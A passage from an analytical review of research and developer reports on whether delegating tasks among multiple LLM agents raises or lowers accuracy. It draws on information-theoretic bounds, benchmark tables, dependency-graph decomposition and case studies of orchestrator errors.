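*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends the argument from one message to a network of agents and includes new evidence in the model. The network's shared inputs (B) include the user's question and any documents that all the agents can read. Other signals (Z), such as the result of a search or a database lookup, enter at only one agent. Everything else that an agent receives is a message from another agent, which the sender wrote from B, Z and earlier messages.

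Let A be the network's final answer and ℓ(A, Y) the penalty for giving that answer when the truth is Y. Then

E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(B, Z),

where E denotes the average and V(B, Z) is the lowest average penalty that a single ideal decision maker could achieve with B and all of Z in front of it. No arrangement of planners, critics and reviewers can get below V. If there are no private signals, designing a team amounts to choosing how to compress B into the last message, M, that reaches the agent who answers.

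Ao and colleagues also work out what the compression costs. Suppose the final agent reports a probability for each possible answer and pays a logarithmic penalty, which is very high for being confident and wrong. The least extra penalty it must pay for having M instead of B is then

I(Y; B | M) = I(Y; B) − I(Y; M),

or exactly the gap between the two sides of the data processing inequality. In a chain of agents, each link adds its own loss to the total, and no link can have a negative one. But a link can have a loss of zero, so a long chain of careful messages may do less harm than one careless summary.

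A critic can therefore lower V by running a test or opening a new source, but not just by rereading the transcript. This result, too, applies to ideal readers, but a real model often misses something on its first reading, and a second reading may catch it.

Handoffs can greatly reduce accuracy. In experiments by Ao and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly when it saw the questions itself. They then set up relays in which the first agent read the question and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

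These results don't estimate how much delegation normally hurts, because the last agent had to pick a letter without seeing the question, and in the three-agent relay the first agent was told to analyse the question but not answer it. An orchestrator keeps the user's question throughout and asks its workers for answers.

On a subset of 50 questions, a three-agent relay scored 58.1% when the agents wrote prose and 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each of the four options. Ao and colleagues attribute the gain to the more structured format. However, the change also meant that the first agent now worked out an answer, so the format may explain only part of the gain.

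Looking up information helped when the model lacked it. On questions about 200 invented entities, a lookup tool raised a single agent's accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. On the ordinary questions, which the model mostly knew already, access to Wikipedia lowered a single agent's score from 90.7% to 87.2%. Two workers whose reports a third agent combined scored 89.8%, both when the two searched Wikipedia and when one used an academic search engine instead.

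This analysis is not an argument against workers that search the web, because they bring in new information. But if they open more pages than the single agent, a higher score may only reflect the extra evidence. A fair test of delegation has to give both systems access to the same evidence.

### Tracing mistakes to individual agents

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where information is lost in three open-source systems that write long research reports with citations: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the searchers' output, and an orchestrator produces the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

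A language model compared a sentence that an agent had written with the inputs that agent had received, checking whether the inputs supported the sentence and whether it kept the necessary citations. An agent that faithfully repeated an earlier agent's mistake was not counted as at fault. On a sample of 50 sentences, the model's verdict matched the human one 76% of the time, so small differences between agents mean little.

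The table gives the percentage of sampled sentences or snippets with a mistake, from 20 research tasks per system.

| Agent and output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: word-for-word snippets from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher: summary of one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Searcher: summary of many pages | 62.0 | – | – |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
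| Reporter: chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator: report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Summaries of one page had mistakes in 0.9% or 14.9% of their sentences, depending on the system, and summaries of many pages had mistakes in 62.0%. This comparison isn't controlled, because the summaries came from different systems running different models. The gap between 0.9% and 14.9% shows how much the model can matter when the task is the same. TrajectoryKit allows a cleaner comparison because all its agents run on the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. Its share of sentences with mistakes rose from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for notes that draw on several sources and 92.5% for the report. The tasks differ in other ways too, but combining sources seems much harder for these models than condensing one.

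Whether this favours a single agent is less clear. Some agent has to combine the sources, and a single agent would do it in one long context. The AI-Q searcher that made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences was itself one agent reading many pages. Hirsch and colleagues did not test a single-agent system, so their figures could equally support giving each worker one page and passing its exact words to the agent that writes the answer.

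They also traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to their source. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors were traced to the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes less often than the researchers did. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were unsupported claims, and the rest were problems with citations. The 84.7% figure probably overstates how often information first goes wrong at the orchestrator, because the tracing works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent with a mistake of its own. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator.

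Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs to AI-Q, each on 50 tasks. One replaced the researchers' notes with snippets from the pages that the notes cited, so that the orchestrator read the original wording. This raised the share of claims with adequate citations from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that were accurate from 87.6% to 94.1%. The other added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt, an instruction not to use information without a citation. This raised the same figures to 69.6% and 91.0%. Neither repair meaningfully changed the overall quality score. The gains in adequately cited claims are tentative, because the standard errors on that measure are three to four points.

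Restoring the original wording made citations slightly more accurate than adding one line of instructions did, but it didn't improve their coverage any more. It should have helped far more if lossy summaries were the main problem. Much of the loss in AI-Q seems to come from careless writing at the end, which could happen with a single agent too. A missing citation also makes a report harder to check, but it doesn't make a short factual answer wrong.

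### What developers have found

The best-known practical case against delegation comes from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagined an orchestrator that splits up the work of cloning the game Flappy Bird. One worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the orchestrator has to combine them. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares such handoffs to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it along a line.

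Yan argued that agents should share their full traces, the complete record of what they read and did. The user's request alone is not enough, because its meaning also depends on the earlier conversation and tool results. Even with shared traces, workers that run at the same time may settle the same open point differently, because they cannot see each other's choices.

Vague subtasks can cause a similar problem in question answering. The worker on the Danube may count the countries along the river while the worker on the Nile counts the countries in its basin, which again wrongly puts the Nile first.

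Yan recommended one continuous agent, with a separate model to handle compaction, and warned that this is hard to get right. But Yan approved of how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used subagents at the time, mostly to answer well-defined questions. The main agent gets the answer, and the investigation stays out of its context. This exception to the argument covers a good deal of web search.

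Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs now worked at Cognition. The company still avoided having several agents write code in parallel, but it had succeeded with designs in which one agent writes and others advise. Yan classed web search subagents separately, as read-only helpers that "mostly resemble tool calls". By that standard, many question-answering systems with workers fall outside the original argument.

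One new finding goes against the advice to share everything. Cognition has one agent review another's code, and the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review worked best when the reviewer started without the writer's context. Yan gives context rot as one reason, and adds that a reviewer without the instructions is more willing to question them. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the reviewer reads the code itself, not a summary. The writer, who knows what the user wanted, then decides which of the reported bugs matter.

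Cognition's remaining problems are mostly with communication between agents. A managing agent tends to give overly detailed instructions about code it doesn't know well, and it assumes that its workers know things it never told them. Workers don't share discoveries that would help other workers unless developers design the system to make them do so. Yan expects training to improve this communication, so Cognition now treats lossy handoffs as a problem that future models may not have.

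Neubig, of the team behind the open-source coding agent OpenHands, makes a similar case for a single agent in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*. Neubig argues that a fixed division of labour fails when a task doesn't fit it. For example, an agent assigned to verify a repair may need to search for the faulty file when only another agent has the search tools. Neubig also argues that summaries between agents lose useful detail and that every extra agent adds code to maintain. The post is undated, but it treats GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 as current models, so it was written well before October 2026 and does not respond to recent systems.

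Neubig proposes giving one capable model all the tools and instructions, but acknowledges that long prompts cost more and can distract the model. Multi-agent systems are still useful when one agent has access to privileged information or when agents act for different people. In those cases no single agent is allowed to hold all the evidence, so a comparison with an agent that can read all of it has no practical meaning.

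The most recent advice of this kind comes from Anthropic, which also makes the best-known case for delegation. *Building agents* (October 2026) advises businesses to consider moving the work of subagents such as routers (which decide where a request should go), planners and subject specialists into the main agent's loop. The main agent can load "skills", which are instructions and tools for a kind of task, when it needs them. Anthropic reports that a single agent with skills often produced better results than a team of subagents or an agent with one enormous prompt, and often cost less and responded faster.

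Part of the explanation is that models have improved and no longer need so much structure around them. Another part is that large companies often let each team build its own subagent, so the system ends up mirroring the organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind its customer service agent and found it hard to keep their tone consistent.

Anthropic would still use subagents under any of three conditions:

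- a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up;
- several tasks need to run in parallel, with fresh contexts that the system can discard afterwards;
- a single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

These conditions match the limits of the theory. A model that is losing track of its context or tools is far from an ideal reader, and parallel workers can find evidence that one agent would not have had time to find. Anthropic cites its own research system as a good use of subagents, so the article narrows its earlier case for delegation but does not withdraw it.

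The advice rests on comparisons in customers' deployments, not on a published controlled trial. Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for these comparisons, and it describes only businesses that benefited from the change, so we don't know how many tried it without benefiting. Customer service agents also do different work from agents that research hard questions. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) provides some controlled evidence for a similar trend in coding. Parallel subagents raised test scores by about 1 to 5 points at up to 3.8 times the cost, and the gain was smaller for a newer model that checked more of its own work.

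## The view that the structure of the question decides

According to the third position, delegation helps when workers can answer the parts of a question independently, and it reduces accuracy when each step needs the result of the one before. Tran and Kiela's questions were chains, in which each fact leads to the next. Anthropic's workers did better on a question about board members, which was a list and so could be split up.

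### A list and a chain

For a list question such as "In which years did the Eiffel Tower, the Sydney Opera House, the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao and the Burj Khalifa open?", an orchestrator can write all four subtasks at once. Each subtask is to find one building's opening year, so no worker needs another worker's answer. The answers are 1889, 1973, 1997 and 2010, and an error in one doesn't affect the others.

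Some questions require a chain of lookups, in which later lookups depend on earlier answers. For example, answering "Who succeeded the monarch who ruled the Sydney Opera House architect's native country when the architect was born?" takes four lookups. The architect was Jørn Utzon, who was born in Copenhagen in 1918. The king of Denmark in 1918 was Christian X, and his successor was Frederik IX.

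If the orchestrator writes all four subtasks at the start, the third has to be something like "Who was the monarch of that country at that time?" The worker has a search engine but not the country or the date. The orchestrator could supply both from memory, if the model can recall that Utzon was a Dane born in 1918. It could give the whole chain to one worker, but that amounts to using a single agent with a handoff at each end. Or it could wait for each reply before writing the next subtask, but then the workers run one after another and save no time.

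An orchestrator that waits for each answer also risks missing details that a later subtask needs. Suppose the second subtask is "In which country was Jørn Utzon born?" and the worker correctly replies "Denmark", but the third subtask also needs his birth year. A single agent would still have Utzon's biography in its context, whereas the orchestrator has to send out another worker or guess.

In the model of one delegated item, with a 0.875 chance of getting each lookup right, four lookups all come out right 59% of the time, whether they form a list or a chain. But a chain tends to lower q, because each subtask must carry forward everything the later steps will need. Delegating a chain also helps less, since there is nothing to search in parallel. Tran and Kiela's results fit this account. With the largest budget, only the two designs that divided a chain among workers were clearly behind the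 single agent.

### Five designs on six sets of tasks

The main experimental evidence for this position comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested 260 combinations of model, design and task set. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. There were five designs:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, where three agents work without communicating and a final step merges their outputs;
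- a centralised system, where an orchestrator directs three workers over several rounds and reviews their replies;
- a decentralised system, where three agents debate and then settle on an answer;
- a hybrid, where an orchestrator directs workers who can also message each other.

Two of the task sets involve looking things up. Finance Agent has questions on subjects such as company earnings, and each question takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes. BrowseComp-Plus has web search questions that draw on several sites. Workbench consists of office tasks such as managing email and calendars. In PlanCraft, the agent crafts items in the game Minecraft. In SWE-bench Verified, it repairs real software, and in Terminal-Bench, it works on a command line. The last two had only 20 tasks each, and the others had 50 or 100.

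The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change under each of the other designs.

| Task set | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.2% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – | −35% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% | −11% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.4% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
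| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% | +1.7% |

The finance and PlanCraft results are the main evidence for this view. On a finance question, one worker could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations, all without waiting for the others. With an orchestrator, the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, each crafting action changes the inventory available for the next, and the multi-agent designs scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

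Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the token budget. They meant all designs to have the same number of tokens, so agents that use tokens on messages have fewer left for tracking the inventory. However, the budgets don't look equal in practice. A single agent could take at most 10 steps per task, while three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns and the centralised system took 27.7. The two had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token.

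Some of the finance gain may therefore come from extra computation. The PlanCraft losses are harder to dismiss because they occurred despite the extra computation. However, a worker that must report back after three steps is also poorly suited to carrying out a long plan.

The web search result matters most for question answering. There, the orchestrator added nothing, and debate added only about three correct answers per hundred questions. Newer models gained more from an orchestrator. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 went from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Only the last gain is large for a test of 100 questions, but all three models improved.

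Further runs on BrowseComp-Plus mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak orchestrator scored 2 to 5 points higher than weak workers under a strong one. Żywot and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that planning limits such systems more than execution does. The differences are small in both experiments, so neither conclusion is secure.

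### Error amplification and the 45% threshold

The analysis has changed a good deal since the December 2025 preprint, which covered 180 combinations and four task sets. In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues emphasize the model's ability, naming the single agent's accuracy as the most robust predictor of whether coordination helps. They call their accuracy threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

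Error amplification has become less important. The preprint's best-known figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a centralised system 4.4 times. The December version defined these figures as ratios of failure rates, which is impossible because the single agent already fails on 53% of tasks, so no system could fail even twice as often. The latest version calls them "trace-level" factors, measured in the text that agents produce while working. Based on the average success rates, independent agents fail about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and the centralised system about 1.01 times as often.

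The ordering still makes sense, because an orchestrator that reviews replies can catch mistakes that a simple merge lets through. The orchestrator also left out fewer facts that an agent had already established (8.3%, against 15.8% to 25.2% for the single agent). But the amplification factors do little to explain the scores, and they matter only in combination with the single agent's accuracy.

The threshold comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. In simplified form, the part that gives the effect of adding agents is

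(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × log(1 + n),

where n is the number of agents and P is the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average. The bracket turns negative once P passes 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that, more agents should make things worse.

The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 260 results also come from only six task sets, and results from the same set are not independent. After correcting for this, the 0.236 term is not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant (p = 0.004) shows only that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. Kim and colleagues count it as support for the threshold, but it does not measure the effect of adding agents.

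The practical check went better, with the threshold right in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The best of the four multi-agent designs beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, and in one of the nine where it scored 45% or higher. But taking the best of four scores on 20 tasks favours the multi-agent designs, since one of the scores will often be high by luck. The orchestrator design on its own beat the single agent in five of the nine lower cases and none of the higher ones. On these tasks, the threshold was a good guide to when not to use an orchestrator, but little better than chance at showing when to use one.

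The full equation has also become weaker. The December version explained 51% of the variation in held-out results, and the latest explains 37%, or 41% with a better measure of model ability. An equation with only model ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out combinations on the same task sets, but for the three newer models it always predicted the hybrid, which was never the best.

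The effects of structure and baseline accuracy are also hard to separate in these data. Finance Agent tasks divide well and have a low baseline, while PlanCraft tasks are sequential and have a high one, so either explanation predicts both results.

### Trajectories as dependency graphs

Kim and colleagues gave each task set a complexity score, but the score can't show whether structure matters. They based it partly on the losses they had observed under coordination, and it is nearly the same for Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419). A better test needs a definition of structure that doesn't depend on the outcome. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for individual runs.

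They call the full sequence of an agent's steps a trajectory. Each step pairs what the agent observed, o, with the action it took, a. Step t depends on an earlier step i if the action at t would have been clearly worse without i in the history H:

Q(a | o, H without step i) < Q(a | o, H) − δ.

Here Q is the expected value of the action and δ is a threshold that rules out trivial effects. Drawing an arrow for every dependency turns the trajectory into a graph. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected pieces when the arrows' directions are ignored. Removing all the bridge edges leaves the subtasks, each of which can go to its own agent.

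The question about the Danish king has an arrow from the architect to the birth, one from the birth to the monarch, and one from the monarch to the successor. All three are bridges, so by this definition a pure chain can be cut anywhere. Some of these cuts are ruled out if a step also depends on a result from further back. For example, if the question also asked how much older the successor was than the architect, the last step would need the birth year as well as the monarch. This would add an arrow from the second step to the fourth. The last three steps would then form a loop, and only the arrow from the architect to the birth would still be a bridge.

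Counting bridges gives an odd result for lists. If the four lookups about buildings all depend on an opening step in which the agent reads the question, and the final answer depends on all four, each lookup has two connections to the rest. Cutting one leaves the other, so the list has no bridges. If the opening step isn't counted, the list has four. Leaving that step out seems sensible, since an orchestrator can copy the question to every worker.

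Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never raises the context cost, C, which is the total amount of earlier material that agents have in their contexts, summed over all steps. If S is the original trajectory and L and R are the parts before and after the bridge, then

C(L) + C(R) ≤ C(S).

Suppose a run has 12 steps, and count one unit each time an earlier step is in the context. The total for a single agent is 0 + 1 + … + 11 = 66. If a bridge joins two halves of six steps and each half goes to a separate agent, the total for each half is 15. The second agent also carries one result from the first half through its own six steps, which adds 6 and brings the total to 36. The proof uses the same comparison for the general case, where the second agent carries one of the first agent's steps after the cut instead of all of them.

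This lemma is about cost, not accuracy. It assumes that the whole trajectory is known and that the context is never compressed, although compaction is now routine. A smaller context may also make a model more accurate, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

For the experiment, Yuan and colleagues built a system called SAIGE that looks for bridges. At each step, it estimates which later steps will need the result. If only one later step needs it and the connection looks like a bridge, SAIGE starts a worker on the part beyond the bridge and waits for the worker to finish. Agents store their results for others to retrieve as needed. SAIGE and the three existing multi-agent methods in the comparison could each use at most four agents.

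The table gives scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Terminal Bench 2.1 has command-line tasks, and NL2Repo requires building a whole software library from a written description. Deep Research Bench II grades research reports against points taken from experts' reports, and AgentIF-OneDay has everyday requests, some involving research or files.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Three other multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
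|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 76.71 | 67.47 to 71.49 | 75.50 |
| NL2Repo | 48.74 | 41.04 to 47.37 | 49.23 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.49 | 48.40 to 54.43 | 55.23 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 53.57 | 52.67 to 65.85 | 71.80 |

The pattern fits the theory. All three of the other methods lost on both coding benchmarks, and two of them gained on both of the others. An analysis of the trajectories found that the coding tasks had fewer bridges. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, SAIGE was 2.0 and 0.8 points behind the single agent on the coding benchmarks, but 2.9 points ahead on research tasks and 12.1 points ahead on everyday tasks.

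Finding the bridges may matter less for research than it appears from the table. With DeepSeek, SAIGE gained 3.7 points on Deep Research Bench II, but an existing method that divides tasks without a bridge test gained 2.9. SAIGE's agents also wrote 20 million tokens, compared with the single agent's 7 million, although they read slightly less. The result on AgentIF-OneDay is stronger because SAIGE beat the next-best method by six points.

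SAIGE's score on AgentIF-OneDay rose from 62.5 with two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six. These tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, which would divide them into just under four parts, close to the best-scoring number of agents. The score on Deep Research Bench II also peaked at four agents, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how many bridges its tasks had, so the match can't be checked there.

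### How much agents must tell each other

A third line of work concerns how many messages a task requires when each agent holds only part of the input. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, divide an input of length N equally among w agents, each an idealised transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They work out the number of messages and the longest sequence of steps that must happen in order, which determines the time taken.

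| Task | Messages | Longest sequence of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: find one fact | constant | constant |
| State tracking: combine a series of changes | grows with w | about N/w + log w |
| Chain of k lookups | about k | about k |

When a question requires recalling a single fact, only one agent has it, and one message delivers it however many agents there are. When a question requires a chain of k lookups, a different agent may hold each answer, so the agents need a new exchange at every step. Adding agents lets the system hold more facts but doesn't make it faster.

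Agents can track state in parallel on some tasks, even though each state depends on the last, if they can summarise a stretch of changes without knowing the starting state. For example, to work out a bank balance in December, four agents can each add up the changes over one quarter without knowing the balance at its start, and their totals combine to give the answer. This is harder in PlanCraft, because the agent has to choose the actions as well as keep track of them.

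They also show that one agent can imitate any team with about the same total computation, so a team can save time but not computation. This supports using a single agent. Like the data processing inequality, though, the result applies to ideal agents that can hold everything in their context.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also ran two Llama models as teams of workers, with fixed rules for who sends what to whom, and compared them with a majority vote among several runs of the same model. When the task was to find one sentence in a text of 10,000 to 100,000 words, the vote failed every time at five combinations of text length and sentence position, while a series of workers, each given one part of the text, never scored below 70%. On chains such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", the vote sometimes won when there were only four links, but workers that answered one link per round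 beat it as the chains grew longer. Their lead was larger with 500 facts than with 100.

Delegating a chain can therefore raise accuracy when the material is too large for one context and the system follows one link at a time. This situation is less common in web search, where any worker can search the whole web, so a single worker could follow the whole chain about the Danish king without sending a message. Workers need to exchange messages only when the evidence is in separate places, as with private databases or a document collection too large for one agent to read.

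### Knowing the structure in time

An orchestrator has to decide how to divide a question before anyone has answered it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the true bridges are known only after the run, and treat orchestration as trying to predict them. On AgentIF-OneDay with DeepSeek, SAIGE's predictions had an F1 score of 0.66, about the same as the best existing method, but fewer of SAIGE's cuts were in the wrong place.

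Missing one dependency when dividing a task can waste a lot of work. In a Terminal Bench task, the agents had to build the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. The division of work did not account for how the build settings depend on the simulator's memory layout. The agent in charge of building kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while the agent in charge of testing kept rebuilding and waiting for a version that worked.

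This problem may be smaller for research questions. When Yuan and colleagues fixed the division of the work before it began, the score fell only from 55.23 to 54.98 on Deep Research Bench II, but from 71.80 to 68.93 on the more varied tasks of AgentIF-OneDay.

The structure also depends on the run as much as on the question. If a model can state without a lookup that Utzon was a Dane born in 1918, only two lookups remain. An agent that finds one page with the opening years of all four buildings has no list to divide among sub-agents. Two models can therefore have different dependency graphs for the same question, and even the same model may take a different route on a second attempt.

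### Independent parts without a gain

Dividing a question correctly doesn't guarantee a better answer. Kim and colleagues describe Workbench as having clear boundaries between subtasks and SWE-bench Verified as decomposable, but the orchestrator scored slightly below the single agent on both. Delegation has also lowered accuracy on lists of short, independent facts.

One reason is that looking up independent facts can require a shared definition. If a user asks when the four buildings were finished, one worker may give 2009 for the Burj Khalifa, when builders completed the exterior, and another may give the year of the opening ceremony for the Guggenheim. The workers don't need each other's answers, but they do need the same definition of "finished", which only the orchestrator can supply.

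Newer results don't follow the 45% threshold rule, under which high single-agent accuracy could be another reason. On BrowseComp, Claude Mythos 5 scored far above 45% as a single agent, and a team still did better. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek, the single agent scored lowest on NL2Repo, where every multi-agent method except SAIGE did worse than the single agent. SAIGE's two large gains came on benchmarks where the single agent had scored above 50. Those two benchmarks award points for parts of a task, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with a success rate. In these results, the kind of task predicts the gains better than the single agent's score does.

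Results on SWE-bench Verified are evidence against the view that the structure of the question decides whether delegation helps. On the same 20 repairs, an orchestrator raised GPT-5 nano's score from 5% to 35% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%. Each score has a margin of error of up to about 20 points, but the weakest models gained and the strongest did not.

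## Do the question and the evidence survive the exchange between agents?

Stojanovska and colleagues tested delegation on lists of short, unrelated facts. Delegation lowered accuracy more often than it raised it, and the losses were largest on facts newer than the models' training data. If only the structure of a question mattered, delegation should do best on such lists, because no worker has to wait for another. The messages between the orchestrator and workers show how the systems lost some of the right answers.

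### Four sets of simple questions

Each prompt asked for one fact about each of several items, such as the release years of five titles. The items came from public lists and databases.

| Dataset | Source | Items per prompt | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Goodreads lists of popular books | 5 | 2014–2019, 120 prompts | 2026, 20 prompts |
| Nobel | Nobel Prize database | 1 to 3 | 2014–2019, 34 prompts | 2025–2026, 12 prompts |
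| GDP | World Bank | 4 | 2019, 30 prompts | 2025, 30 prompts |
| Products | iF Design Award winners | 4 | 2021, 30 prompts | 2026, 30 prompts |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their knowledge cutoffs fall between June 2024 and July 2025.

Each model ran in four configurations. With no tools, it answered from memory. As a single agent, it could search the web and open pages. Under forced delegation, the orchestrator had to send every item to workers. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could answer an item itself if it knew the answer.

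The runs without tools confirm that the split at the cutoff worked. The models got none of the new book or Nobel items right from memory, and at most 6% of the new GDP items. GPT-5 scored 93% on the older books from memory and only 95% with search.

### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21, better in 10 and equally well in one. If delegation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still come up about 7% of the time. Average accuracy differed only on facts from after the cutoff, which is more informative than the overall count. On earlier facts, both systems averaged 0.77. On later facts, the single agent averaged 0.75 and forced delegation 0.66.

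The table shows three of the datasets. Each cell gives the single agent's accuracy, then the accuracy under forced delegation.

| Model | Books, old | Books, new | GDP, old | GDP, new | Nobel, old | Nobel, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.35 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.93 → 0.90 |
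| GPT-OSS | 0.74 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.92 → 0.73 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.82 |
| Qwen | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.30 → 0.34 | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.82 → 1.00 | 0.28 → 0.39 |

The largest loss was GPT-5's on the GDP figures for 2025, where accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.35. With optional delegation it was little better, at 0.43. That GDP loss and GPT-5's loss on new books account for more than half of the average gap after the cutoff, so the general warning about new facts depends heavily on one model's results.

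Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-OSS gained from forced delegation in any condition. Qwen gained in six of its eight conditions, by up to 25 points on the new products, and Claude accounted for the other four gains. Qwen was the weakest single agent on all three datasets in the table and made the fewest searches and page visits. Forced delegation may have helped it by making it look up each item separately.

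Most of the individual differences are uncertain. The two systems' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in only five of the table's 24 comparisons. Four of these are losses, all with GPT-5 or GPT-OSS, and the fifth is Qwen's gain on the older Nobel items. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is a strict test, because both systems answered the same prompts. But the new Nobel set has only 24 items, and Qwen's score of 0.28 on it could plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 0.53.

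In the model of one delegated item, the answer is correct with probability q × w × k. If the workers were as accurate as the single agent, the average scores after the cutoff would mean that the two handoffs preserved 0.66/0.75, or 88%, of the right answers. The same calculation gives 39% for GPT-5 on the new GDP figures. But the workers may have been less accurate, so the scores can't show whether the loss occurred in the handoffs, and one has to check the messages to find out.

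### When the subtask asks about something else

The questions about books gave titles but not authors, and didn't specify whether a title belonged to a novel, a film or a song. Orchestrators often added these details when they wrote a subtask. To measure this, Stojanovska and colleagues had another model compare the first subtask for each book with the user's question and list what the orchestrator had added. For the single agent, they compared its first search query instead.

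Orchestrators added more than single agents did. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 specified the medium for up to 98% of the older books. The table gives the percentage of these additions that were correct.

| Model | Single agent, old | Single agent, new | Forced delegation, old | Forced delegation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 63 | 93 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS | 58 | 28 | 58 | 21 |
| Qwen | 82 | – | 69 | 22 |
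| Claude | 99 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

These percentages cover only the cases in which a model added a medium, so some may be based on very few books. The pattern is the same for authors. When GPT-5's orchestrator named an author, it was right 95% of the time for older books and never for new ones.

One of the new titles was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 instead asked its worker for the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The worker correctly replied 2015, so the final answer was wrong. The only error was in the question GPT-5 sent (q).

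The worker doesn't always correct a bad subtask, even when it finds the right page. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5, the orchestrator, sent the worker a subtask about the most notable film or short film with exactly that title. The novel appeared three times in the worker's search results. The worker still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted the guess.

Still, GPT-5 got 60% of the new books right under forced delegation. If every wrong medium had led to a wrong answer, GPT-5 could have added a medium for at most about 43% of the new titles. So either it added one much less often than it did for older books, or many workers found the right book despite a wrong description. The second possibility is a form of recovery, which the product q × w × k leaves out.

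A single agent can make the same bad guess, but it is more likely to notice the mistake because it still has the user's question, its earlier guess and the search results in one context. It also works through all five titles, so if the first two turn out to be novels from 2026, it can infer that the third probably is too. A worker that receives only one title and the word "song" has none of these clues.

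The study probably overstates how often this would happen with more carefully worded questions. Bare titles force a model to guess, and adding "these five novels" would remove most of the ambiguity. Redefinition also can't easily explain the largest loss, because a country and a year are much less ambiguous than a title.

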